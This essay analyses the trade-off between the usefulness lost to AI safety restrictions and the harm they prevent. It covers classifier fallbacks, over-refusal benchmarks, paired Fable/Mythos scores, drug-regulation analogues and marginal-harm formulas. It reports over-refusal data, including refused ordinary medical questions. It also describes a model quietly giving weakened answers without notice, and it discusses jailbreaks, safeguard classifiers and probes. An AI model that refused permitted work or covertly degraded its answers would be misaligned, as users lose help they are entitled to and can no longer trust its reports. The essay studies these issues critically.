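# Weighing the usefulness lost to AI safety restrictions against the harm they prevent

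## Restrictions on AI models and on risky medicines

A safety restriction is any limit on what an AI model will do, or on who may use it, imposed to prevent harm. Developers restrict their most capable models mainly because some skills are dual-use. The knowledge that helps one researcher design a vaccine could help someone else make a weapon. But the restrictions also make the models less useful to people who mean no harm. How much usefulness these people lose depends on whether the restricted model is compared with an unrestricted model, a more narrowly restricted one, or no model at all.

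In June 2026, researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston put 500 questions from a public collection of ordinary health searches to Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic had just released as its most capable public model. A safeguard flagged nearly half of the questions and switched them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*). When the researchers asked "Can you survive ovarian cancer?", a notice of the switch appeared before any answer, but Fable fully answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" Fable also answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, while the same question about low blood pressure went to Opus. The researchers recorded only the switch, not what Opus then wrote, so their data cannot show that anyone would have received a worse answer.

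At launch, Anthropic had set Fable not to answer most requests about biology and chemistry, even on subjects unrelated to weapons, such as ovarian cancer. It admitted that these safeguards were stricter than it would like. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August post that announced a narrower filter, explains that useful and dangerous work in biology often look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company could have held the model back until it had a better filter, which it estimated would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, releasing Fable with the crude filter deprived users of nothing and gave them a strong model for everything else, but they still lost some usefulness compared with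 a Fable that answers questions about cancer.

### How developers restrict a model

Some restrictions are built into the model itself. In trained refusal, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, so the same network that could have written the answer writes the refusal. A determined user can sometimes get around this with an unusual prompt, called a jailbreak, so developers add further safeguards.

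A safeguard classifier blocked the ovarian cancer question. This is a smaller, separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it rates as risky. To build the August version of its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, made new training examples from them, and retrained the classifier. Because the classifier is separate, the company could do this without changing Fable. The classifier screens everything the model reads, so a file or web search result can trigger a block even when the user typed nothing risky, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. It can also block an answer partway through, and a few answers in the Boston test began normally and then broke off.

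When an AI model's safeguards block a request, the simplest response is a refusal. Anthropic's own apps instead rerun the request on an Opus model, show a notice, and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. This is safe only to the extent that the second model lacks the dangerous skill. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Opus also has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

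Anthropic was at first less open about how it restricted requests on cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) described a paragraph deep in the 319-page system card for Fable, the safety document that accompanies the model, according to which Fable would give weaker answers to these requests without telling the user. Researchers objected within hours, and two days after the launch the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's apology and its promise to make these blocks visible. According to the apology, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect few harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard in order to ship quickly, and called that "the wrong tradeoff".

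Other restrictions limit who may use a model. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and adds more as its safeguards improve. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and it waited until June to offer a model of that strength to everyone. A trusted access program gives a less restricted model to people or organizations that pass a check, while the public gets the stricter version. The bluntest measure is withdrawal, which takes a released model away from its users.

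### Fable and Mythos

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which it releases to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the two as configurations "sharing identical model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it can do. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, some of which are relaxed in Mythos depending on the user's field. Under plans Anthropic announced in June, a biologist would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on. Anthropic kept both configurations in version 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

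When a model fails at a task, an outsider often cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard interfered. A tester with access to two configurations of the model that differ in their safeguards can give both the same task under the same conditions. A consistent gap between their results comes from the safeguards and shows how much they reduce the model's performance on that task.

### Who decides

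The developer makes most of these choices, since it trains the refusals, sets the classifiers and picks the first users. A company that builds its own product on the model also makes some, perhaps without noticing. It reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and the fallback to Opus stays off until the company configures it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,945 refusals of medical test questions sent to Fable through the API. Each refusal was labelled as coming from Fable, never Opus, probably because the fallback was off. So a patient who asks a question in the Claude app may get an answer from Opus, while a doctor who asks the same thing through a hospital's own software gets a refusal if nobody there has switched the fallback on.

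Governments can overrule a developer's decisions about both general release and trusted access. Three days after Fable's launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable and Mythos. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then withdrew both models from all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A set of US organizations regained trusted access to Mythos only after the government approved it.

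### Medicines and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar choice for much longer. It decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, based on evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Approving a drug too early can injure patients, while approving it too late leaves sick people without a treatment that would have helped them. The harm from late approval is harder to see because injury reports cover only drugs that patients have taken.

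Some drugs are valuable but too dangerous for ordinary prescribing. The FDA can require their manufacturers to put in place a safety program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Its strictest rules, the elements to assure safe use (ETASU), restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. A doctor may need special training, a pharmacy may need certification, and a patient may have to join a registry or show a laboratory result. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) reports 73 active programs in January 2025, 69 of which had ETASU. Thalidomide, which treats a blood cancer but causes severe birth defects, has a program, as does the acne drug isotretinoin. US law limits the burden these rules may place on patients, and the FDA can end a program it no longer thinks necessary, as it decided to do for the schizophrenia drug clozapine.

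Under a 1976 law, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have to meet only general rules on matters like labeling and manufacturing quality. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet controls specific to the type of device, and the maker usually has to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, are the riskiest, and the maker generally must give the FDA evidence that the device itself is safe and effective before selling it.

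Both systems restrict products that people need, and both have decades of records on the results, though the records are far from perfect. Toyserkani and colleagues, some of whom worked at the FDA, acknowledge complaints about the administrative work that REMS programs create for clinicians and patients, as well as doubts about whether the programs are effective and whether the manufacturers' data are good enough to tell. The comparison with AI is also limited because most drug and device rules protect the person who uses the product, whereas restrictions on AI models mostly protect other people from the user. Patients with prescriptions seldom make a sustained effort to avoid a required blood test, although opioid programs are a closer comparison because they have to deal with abuse. Medicine therefore probably provides better evidence about the drawbacks of restrictions than about how much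 deliberate misuse they stop.

### False positives and false negatives

A safeguard that sorts requests can block a benign request, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the benign ones.

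| | The safeguard blocks it | The safeguard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** (100) | 99 correct blocks | 1 false negative |
| **Benign request** (999,900) | 9,999 false positives | 989,901 correct answers |

Although this classifier is accurate by most standards, about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are benign because harmful requests are so rare.

Developers add to the false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In its public posts, Anthropic counts these blocks as false positives, but in the system card for version 5.1 it uses the term only for blocks it did not intend, which excludes the margin. Under that narrower definition, a company could report very few false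 positives while blocking a great many harmless requests. The broader definition is better for judging what users lose, because a user whose harmless request is blocked loses the same help whether or not the developer intended the block.

A classifier can learn that questions about surviving cancer are harmless, but it can't easily distinguish a virologist from a would-be attacker who sends the same request, because it has little information about the sender. Whether it allows or refuses the request, it will be wrong about one of them, which is the main argument for checking who is asking.

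Otherwise, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the developer in the example loosened the filter until it blocked only 0.1% of benign requests and caught 90% of harmful ones, it would let through about 9,000 more benign requests and nine more harmful ones. Many people would accept that exchange if the nine were requests for help with fake invoices, but few would if they were steps toward making a pathogen. The example leaves open how much usefulness it is right to give up for how much safety, and who should decide.

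## What a restriction costs in usefulness, and how to measure it

The capability cost of a safety restriction is the value that legitimate users lose because of it, compared with a stated alternative. The same release can be less useful than one alternative and more useful than another, as with Fable's launch. A developer deciding whether to loosen a filter should compare the filtered model with a less filtered one. If it is deciding whether to launch, it should compare the filtered model with what its customers would use in the meantime, usually its previous model.

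A simple formula covers most cases:

capability cost = (legitimate requests affected × average value lost per request) + other costs

A restriction affects both false positives and dual-use work that the developer blocks on purpose, such as a virologist's ordinary research. The value lost per request depends on what the user gets instead. If the model simply refuses, the user loses the full value of the answer, minus whatever they can find elsewhere. If the request falls back to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for an easy question.

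The safeguard's other drawbacks do not depend on how many requests it blocks. Somebody has to pay for the computing that screens every request. People who want a less restricted model have to apply for it. If the developer holds a model back for weeks to improve the filter, everyone has to wait to use the model.

Some users also lose privacy. When Fable 5 launched, they had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on those terms because the questions are secret, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. A count of refusals would not include this loss because the questions were never sent to the model. Anthropic later offered eligible businesses the model without this retention, as it announced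 in *Made with Fable 5.1* in September 2026.

The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of how much usefulness a restriction removes. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. A request with 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 30 cents. If a classifier blocks it and the user gives up, Anthropic loses at most 30 cents, even though the block may set the user back an afternoon. If a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee and stays after being refused, the company loses no revenue.

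Lost revenue can also overstate the loss to society. Suppose a hospital moves its contract to a competitor with an equally good model. Anthropic loses the contract, but the competitor gains it, and the only loss to society is the effort of switching. An estimate of society's loss should combine users' losses with the net change in profits across all the companies.

### Over-refusal tests

The easiest way to look for false positives is to send a model harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count how many it refuses. XSTest and OR-Bench are public collections of such questions.

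The people who write these tests choose questions likely to provoke a refusal, so the results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will be refused. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses against jailbreaks on six small open models, using safe questions from XSTest and 1,000 safe questions from real users. Over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest.

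Their results also show that choosing a defense by its over-refusal score alone can make a model less safe. One defense, which rewords each request before the model sees it, seldom led to refusals of safe questions, but it raised a Llama model's acceptance of harmful requests from 7.5% to 31.5%. Another defense, Self-Defend, makes the model reflect on a request before it answers. It cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2-7B accepted from 15% to 0.5%, but it led Gemma-2-9B to fully refuse more than half of the safe XSTest questions.

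A good score may also apply only to the subjects in the test. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal in areas such as users' wellbeing and bias, but at the same launch its classifier blocked almost all biology. A biology teacher would not have expected this from the reported rates alone.

Refusal counts also miss answers that are merely worse. To find these, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, took four open models and made a copy of each with most of its tendency to refuse removed. They did this by editing the model's weights to cancel one internal pattern associated with refusing. Both versions then answered the same harmless questions from XSTest, OR-Bench and a harder subset of OR-Bench, in English and five other languages. A third model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful. For each language L, the researchers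 defined the cost as the probability that the edited copy wins:

Cost(L) = P(answer without safety training beats answer with it, in language L)

In most cases, the loss of usefulness was greater in other languages than in English. On the hardest questions, differences in refusals explained most of this gap. On XSTest and ordinary OR-Bench, refusal rates were usually about the same across languages but the gap remained, so worse answers accounted for much of it. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more usable advice or covered more ground. A user would have trouble noticing this difference, since an answer can seem complete even when it leaves out useful steps.

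The study's results can mislead in the same way as those of the refusal tests. Qwen3's safety training hardly worked in several languages, which is the only reason it seemed to reduce usefulness so little in them. Chinese speakers, by contrast, got nearly the same protection as English speakers but lost more usefulness with most of the models.

A win rate is also a crude measure of value, because a win counts the same whether the better response is a slightly clearer paragraph or a full answer in place of a refusal. The edited copy may differ from the original in ways unrelated to safety, although Yoon and colleagues compared the two on ordinary tasks to check for this. Their results also concern safety training inside the model. A separate classifier leaves the answer unchanged unless it flags something, so most of the loss with Fable should come from visible blocks and from the weaker model's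 answers.

### Refusals in real traffic

A developer can avoid the artificial questions by running its classifier on real user requests. Anthropic has published such results for two generations of a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and used 23.7% more compute. The next generation reduced these figures to 0.05% and about 1%.

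Most of the saving in computing comes from a lightweight first check. While a model writes, it produces internal numbers that it would normally discard, and a simple formula called a probe can use them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. A false alarm from the probe doesn't affect the user, because it only sends the exchange to that classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also uses two stages, the first of which checks whether the subject is biology.

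Anthropic described the change in refusals as an 87% drop. That seems too generous. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the new system, also tested their own version of the old design and got a much lower starting figure:

| Classifier system | Computing added (last generation = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
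| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The earlier figure of 0.38% probably came from a different model and different traffic. The final version refused somewhat more often than the two designs before it, but it needed much less computing power and resisted jailbreaks better.

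Suppose, for illustration, that a developer handles a million requests a day at two cents of computing each, and that a user loses $2 whenever the classifier blocks a harmless request. With Anthropic's figures for the first-generation classifier, users lose $7,600 a day and the extra computing costs $4,740. With its figures for the second generation, users lose $1,000 a day and the extra computing costs $200. Counting only refusals would leave out the computing cost, which is more than a third of the first generation's total.

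The 0.05% comes from a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it includes harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so the true rate of false positives is a little lower. But a rate per request can understate the problem for people who use AI agents, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one job. If each call had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a job with 200 calls would have almost a 10% chance of at least one block. In practice, blocks cluster by subject, so most jobs would have none and a few would have many.

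Fable's safeguards cover much more than these classifiers did, so 0.05% is not a reliable figure for Fable. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, but that index contains far more hard science than most people's daily questions.

### The same model with and without safeguards

Mythos and Fable allow a more direct comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's scores in this table include the parts of tasks that an Opus model finished after a block. The last column shows the score of an Opus model working alone, which is roughly what users would have had if Anthropic had released neither.

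| Test | Mythos | Fable | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (June 2026) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (June 2026) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (September 2026) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% (Opus 5) |

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, and the safeguards barely lowered the score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands to a computer, many of them related to science, such as computational biology and physics simulation. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on it and 3.5 points above Opus 5. The safeguards therefore removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5, but users were probably still better off with Fable 5.1 than with no release.

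Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the errors were independent, the true gap between Mythos and Fable could be from about zero to ten points. Both models did the same tasks, which probably narrows that range. Fable's lead over Opus is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The June results allow a rough estimate of the value lost per blocked task. Classifiers blocked Fable 5 in 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. If Fable did as well as Mythos when no block occurred, the whole 3.7-point gap between them came from the blocked attempts, where the success rate must have fallen by about 18 points. That is much more than the 5.3 points by which Mythos beat Opus 4.8 over the whole test. The classifiers may have blocked the tasks on which the stronger model helped most, or switching models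 partway through a task may itself lower the success rate. With only a few hundred attempts, luck could also explain a good part of the difference.

Outside testers could not make this comparison at launch because Mythos 5 was not public. They even had trouble telling which model had answered. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a switch to Opus appeared only in a separate log, which testers had to search. Through the API, they got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus. Each group then had to decide whether to count a blocked question as a failure, count Opus's answer, or leave the question out.

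Leaving out the blocked tasks can also skew the results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus took over. The safeguards may not explain the whole difference, because the blocked tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder. A fair comparison would test an unrestricted Fable on those same tasks.

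Anthropic itself also scores blocked tasks in different ways. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a safeguard stepped in. On the other tests in the same announcement, it let an Opus model finish the task and counted the result. Fable's OSWorld 2.0 score is therefore not directly comparable with its other scores.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, while a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Both points are true, and they are a reason to publish both scores with a date. The difference between the scores is the capability lost to the classifiers. The score without them is the better guide to what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, and the score with them is the better guide to what a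 customer is paying for.

### When a small average hides a large loss

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Fable's score on the company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with Opus's answers to 74.92% without them. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

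A company that bought Fable because of its overall index would have learned almost nothing about how well it would serve a biologist. For example, if 400 of a million requests come from virologists, a classifier that blocks all 400 and another 100 at random has a refusal rate of only 0.05%, even though the virologists can't use the model at all.

With the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, Fable still got 93% of the GPQA questions right, because Opus 4.8 is strong in science. For questions like these, each request loses little usefulness as long as the fallback is on.

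The fallback helps less with harder work. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many medicines. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% typical for the field. A scientist who gives this kind of work to Fable gets a response from an Opus model instead.

People who test computer security also lose a lot. Companies hire them to break into their systems before criminals do, and they often have to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is serious. Anthropic gave several models known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Mythos 5.1 produced one in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 did in 131. In September 2026, Anthropic told security workers whose tasks Fable blocks to use Opus 5 under its verification program until that program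 included Mythos. On this task, even verified testers therefore had a model that succeeded about half as often as Mythos 5.1.

Developers could make such losses visible by reporting the block rate for each field and the number of users who have more than, say, a tenth of their requests blocked. An average over all traffic mostly reflects people who write emails and ordinary code, who are unlikely to trigger a biology filter.

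### Changes over time

Anthropic reported its two best-known improvements as percentage reductions without giving the starting rates. In August 2026 it said a new biology filter had cut fallbacks by about 85%, and in September it said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Users can tell from these figures that the filters interfere less than before, but not how often they still do. For example, an 85% cut leaves 1.5% of requests blocked if the old rate was 10%, and 0.15% if it was 1%.

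Anthropic also described the biology figure in two ways. In August it described a fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September it said the filter fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures could differ a lot for a professional. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus after the August change, so a toxicologist might have noticed no improvement.

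The cybersecurity figure combines two changes. Anthropic made the filter more accurate, so it stops fewer requests that it was never supposed to block. Anthropic also decided to let Fable look for flaws in source code, which it had previously blocked as too risky. Both changes help users, but only the first is clearly a gain in accuracy. Anthropic's summary doesn't separate them and describes the whole 60% as fewer false positives.

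Users' behavior can also distort the trend. If biologists give up on Fable after a week of blocked questions, the number of blocks falls, but the biologists are no better off. A developer can partly avoid this by running the old and new filters on the same stored requests. Anthropic did something like this for defensive programming. It took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and used another model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. This method is fairer than counting blocks each month, but it leaves out people who never brought their work to Claude because they expected a refusal.

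### Putting a value on the loss

None of these measures gives the value lost per request, which is half of the formula. Economists would start with willingness to pay, the most that a person would give for something. Consumer surplus is that amount minus the price. Suppose a biologist would pay $500 a month for an unrestricted model and $100 for the restricted one, and the price of either is $100. She subscribes in both cases, so the developer's revenue is the same, but the restriction reduces her consumer surplus from $400 a month to zero.

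Researchers can estimate how much people value a product by offering them real money to go without it for a month and seeing who accepts. For a safety restriction, a developer could give a random group of harmless users a narrower filter, then ask what payment they would take to go back to the old one. This would work well enough for questions about lab results or homework, but badly for dangerous subjects, because the developer would have to weaken the filter to run the experiment.

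Willingness to pay also leaves out benefits to people who are not customers. If a better model helps a graduate student find a drug a year earlier, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the student may not be able to pay much for the model. For medical research, then, the total users would pay is probably far below what society loses from a restriction.

Time is easier to estimate. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defense for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Independent experts judged that the resulting plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, or 72.5 on average. Two people working 16 hours each put in about four working days, so the apparent average saving is more than 68 days. At a hypothetical wage of $400 a day, that is about $27,000 per plan.

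The experts compared Mythos with no AI at all, but a blocked Fable user still has Opus, so the days saved don't measure how much usefulness blocking biology on Fable takes away. If Opus would have saved 60 of those days, the restriction adds about eight days of work. The actual number is unknown because the exercise had no Opus group. The 72.5 days are also a judgment made after reading the plans, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. A better experiment would randomly assign similar biologists to do the same task with Mythos or with Fable and its Opus fallback, then compare both time and quality.

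### Limits that users could not detect

Fable's original limits on AI research are a good test of the definition because they weakened answers without notifying the user, so there were no refusals to count. They applied to work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or computer clusters used to train them. According to the original system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could weaken answers by changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

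The restriction affects about 0.03% of requests overall, but the share could be much higher for the organizations that send them. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and these sent an average number of requests, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%. An AI laboratory could easily be a heavy user, so the true share may be nearer 3%.

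A quietly weakened answer could also lose more value per request than a refusal. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask another model or a colleague, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend a week on bad advice or drop a good idea because it seemed to fail. She is then worse off than with no answer, so the loss exceeds the whole value of a good one. With an honest fallback to a weaker model, this can happen only if that model makes a serious mistake.

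Covert limits can also waste the time of people whose requests are never limited. After the news came out, anyone doing technical work with AI had reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an ordinary error or a deliberate one. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complaining that the model would become "a bit dumb" on the AI side of work on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that the classifier was narrow and would not affect most AI research, but users could not check this. Out of a million requests, 300 would get a weakened answer. At half an hour each, those answers would waste 150 hours in total. If suspicion led people to take one extra minute to check each of another 10,000 answers, the checking would take about 167 hours.

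Over-refusal tests would not have detected any of this, and neither would counting fallbacks or complaints about blocked requests. A comparison like Yoon and colleagues', which sends the same questions to the model with and without the intervention, could have detected it, but only Anthropic was in a good position to run one. The definition still covers this loss, because it depends on what users lose rather than what they notice, but outsiders could not have measured it.

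The case also raises the question of who counts as a legitimate user. This should include anyone whose work is lawful and not meant to harm others, even if the developer's terms prohibit it. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, so the company could argue that these users had no claim to good answers. Accepting that argument would let any developer reduce its measured loss of usefulness to zero by prohibiting whatever it blocks. Anthropic's stated worry was that faster AI development elsewhere could be dangerous if other companies had weaker safeguards. If that is right, the danger counts as a harm the restriction prevents, but the researchers' loss still counts.

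Within two days Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus, though The Next Web (2026) noted that the restriction itself remained. The change should lower the loss per request, because users now know when to look elsewhere. It may also increase the number of requests affected, because a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Most users still seem better off, since a hidden false positive can make them distrust all their other answers, which is worse than knowingly losing one.

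Disclosure in one case does not completely remove the doubt, because a company that has secretly weakened answers once could do so again. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that AI companies should make guarantees about what happens when a model runs, and take them as seriously as their published descriptions of how it should behave. A simple first guarantee would be never to weaken an answer without notice. The company could still restrict the same requests, and users who got a bad answer without notice could assume it was the best the model could do.

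## What a restriction prevents, and how to estimate it

The harm that a restriction prevents is the difference between two worlds: one in which the developer imposes the restriction, and one in which it releases the same model without it. Nobody can observe both, so an estimate has to build the difference from parts:

harm prevented = attempts × added chance of success because of the model × damage per success × share the restriction stops

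Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals a year try to break into company networks, and that an unrestricted model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%. If each break-in costs the victim $400,000, the model adds 30 break-ins and $12 million of damage a year. A restriction that stops 80% of this added damage prevents $9.6 million. A developer that applied the 80% to all 50 break-ins would claim to have prevented $16 million, which is too high because 20 of them would have happened without the model.

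The formula simplifies by treating the number of attempts as fixed. If a model makes an attack cheap or easy, people who would never have tried may do so, and their whole chance of success counts as added harm.

### Marginal harm

Marginal harm is the harm a capability adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. The formula therefore uses the added chance of success rather than the total chance.

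Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in free logging software that ran on a vast number of servers. Attackers could use the flaw to take control of those servers. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, that would have been a severe failure. Today the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the same answer from the model would not help an attacker.

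The example comes from the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published after it restored Fable 5. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The sum of the scores sets the level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If a jailbreak takes the attacker no further than existing tools, assessors rate it CJS-0 without scoring the other factors.

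Adding scores is consistent with a formula that multiplies if each point stands for a several-fold increase, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as with logarithms. The rule about stopping early has the same effect as multiplying by zero. However, the scale leaves out the number of attackers and only partly accounts for damage, so a rating cannot replace an estimate of the harm.

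Developers seldom measure marginal harm directly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare a model systematically with existing tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception. It compares Beam, a model made by the AI company Reflection, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Reflection gave twenty novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using only the model it assigned them. Experts had identified 14 things a workable plan should contain. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

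Reflection cautions that the study's result is not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. If the result holds, Beam would add little to what a novice could already get. The help from Kimi K3 could still be harmful despite the low score. If several companies release similar models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to the others, even if together they add a great deal. This weakens the argument that a developer can loosen restrictions because its model adds little.

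The baseline also changes quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months. A restriction on a hacking skill may therefore prevent marginal harm for only about half a year, which would cut the $9.6 million in the example to $4.8 million. The delay is worth more if defenders use it to fix the flaws a model could find. AISI also warned that this trend is not enough to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in hacking ability.

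### How many people try

The number of attempts is the hardest factor for outsiders to estimate. Governments know more than AI companies about the plans of dangerous groups, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A developer sees suspicious requests but usually cannot tell who is making them.

Investigations give a better count of attempted misuse than blocked requests do. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes how automated systems and human reviewers look into suspicious biology requests. In extreme cases, the company may notify the police. Even a full list of these investigations would miss anyone who used another company's model or went undetected.

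Past attacks offer some guidance. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet it failed to make effective biological weapons in the early 1990s. It later killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Such groups are rare. But attackers then needed expert colleagues, so this history may be of little help in predicting how many people would try once a model could replace those experts. In cybercrime, by contrast, attempts happen constantly, so the main uncertainty is how much a model improves each one.

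### Whether AI helps novices with biology

The best evidence on the added chance of success comes from uplift trials. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, set both groups the same harmless or hypothetical task, and compare the results. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does.

The uplift on written tasks is large. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those written with the help of Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher and had far fewer critical errors than those written with only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023 with weaker models found no significant difference.

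Outsiders have trouble interpreting such scores. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noted that Anthropic had not published its grading rubric. The company's threshold for significant added risk was also puzzling, because it was five times the internet-only score of 25%. A plan would have to score 125% to reach it, which is impossible unless the scale went above 100%.

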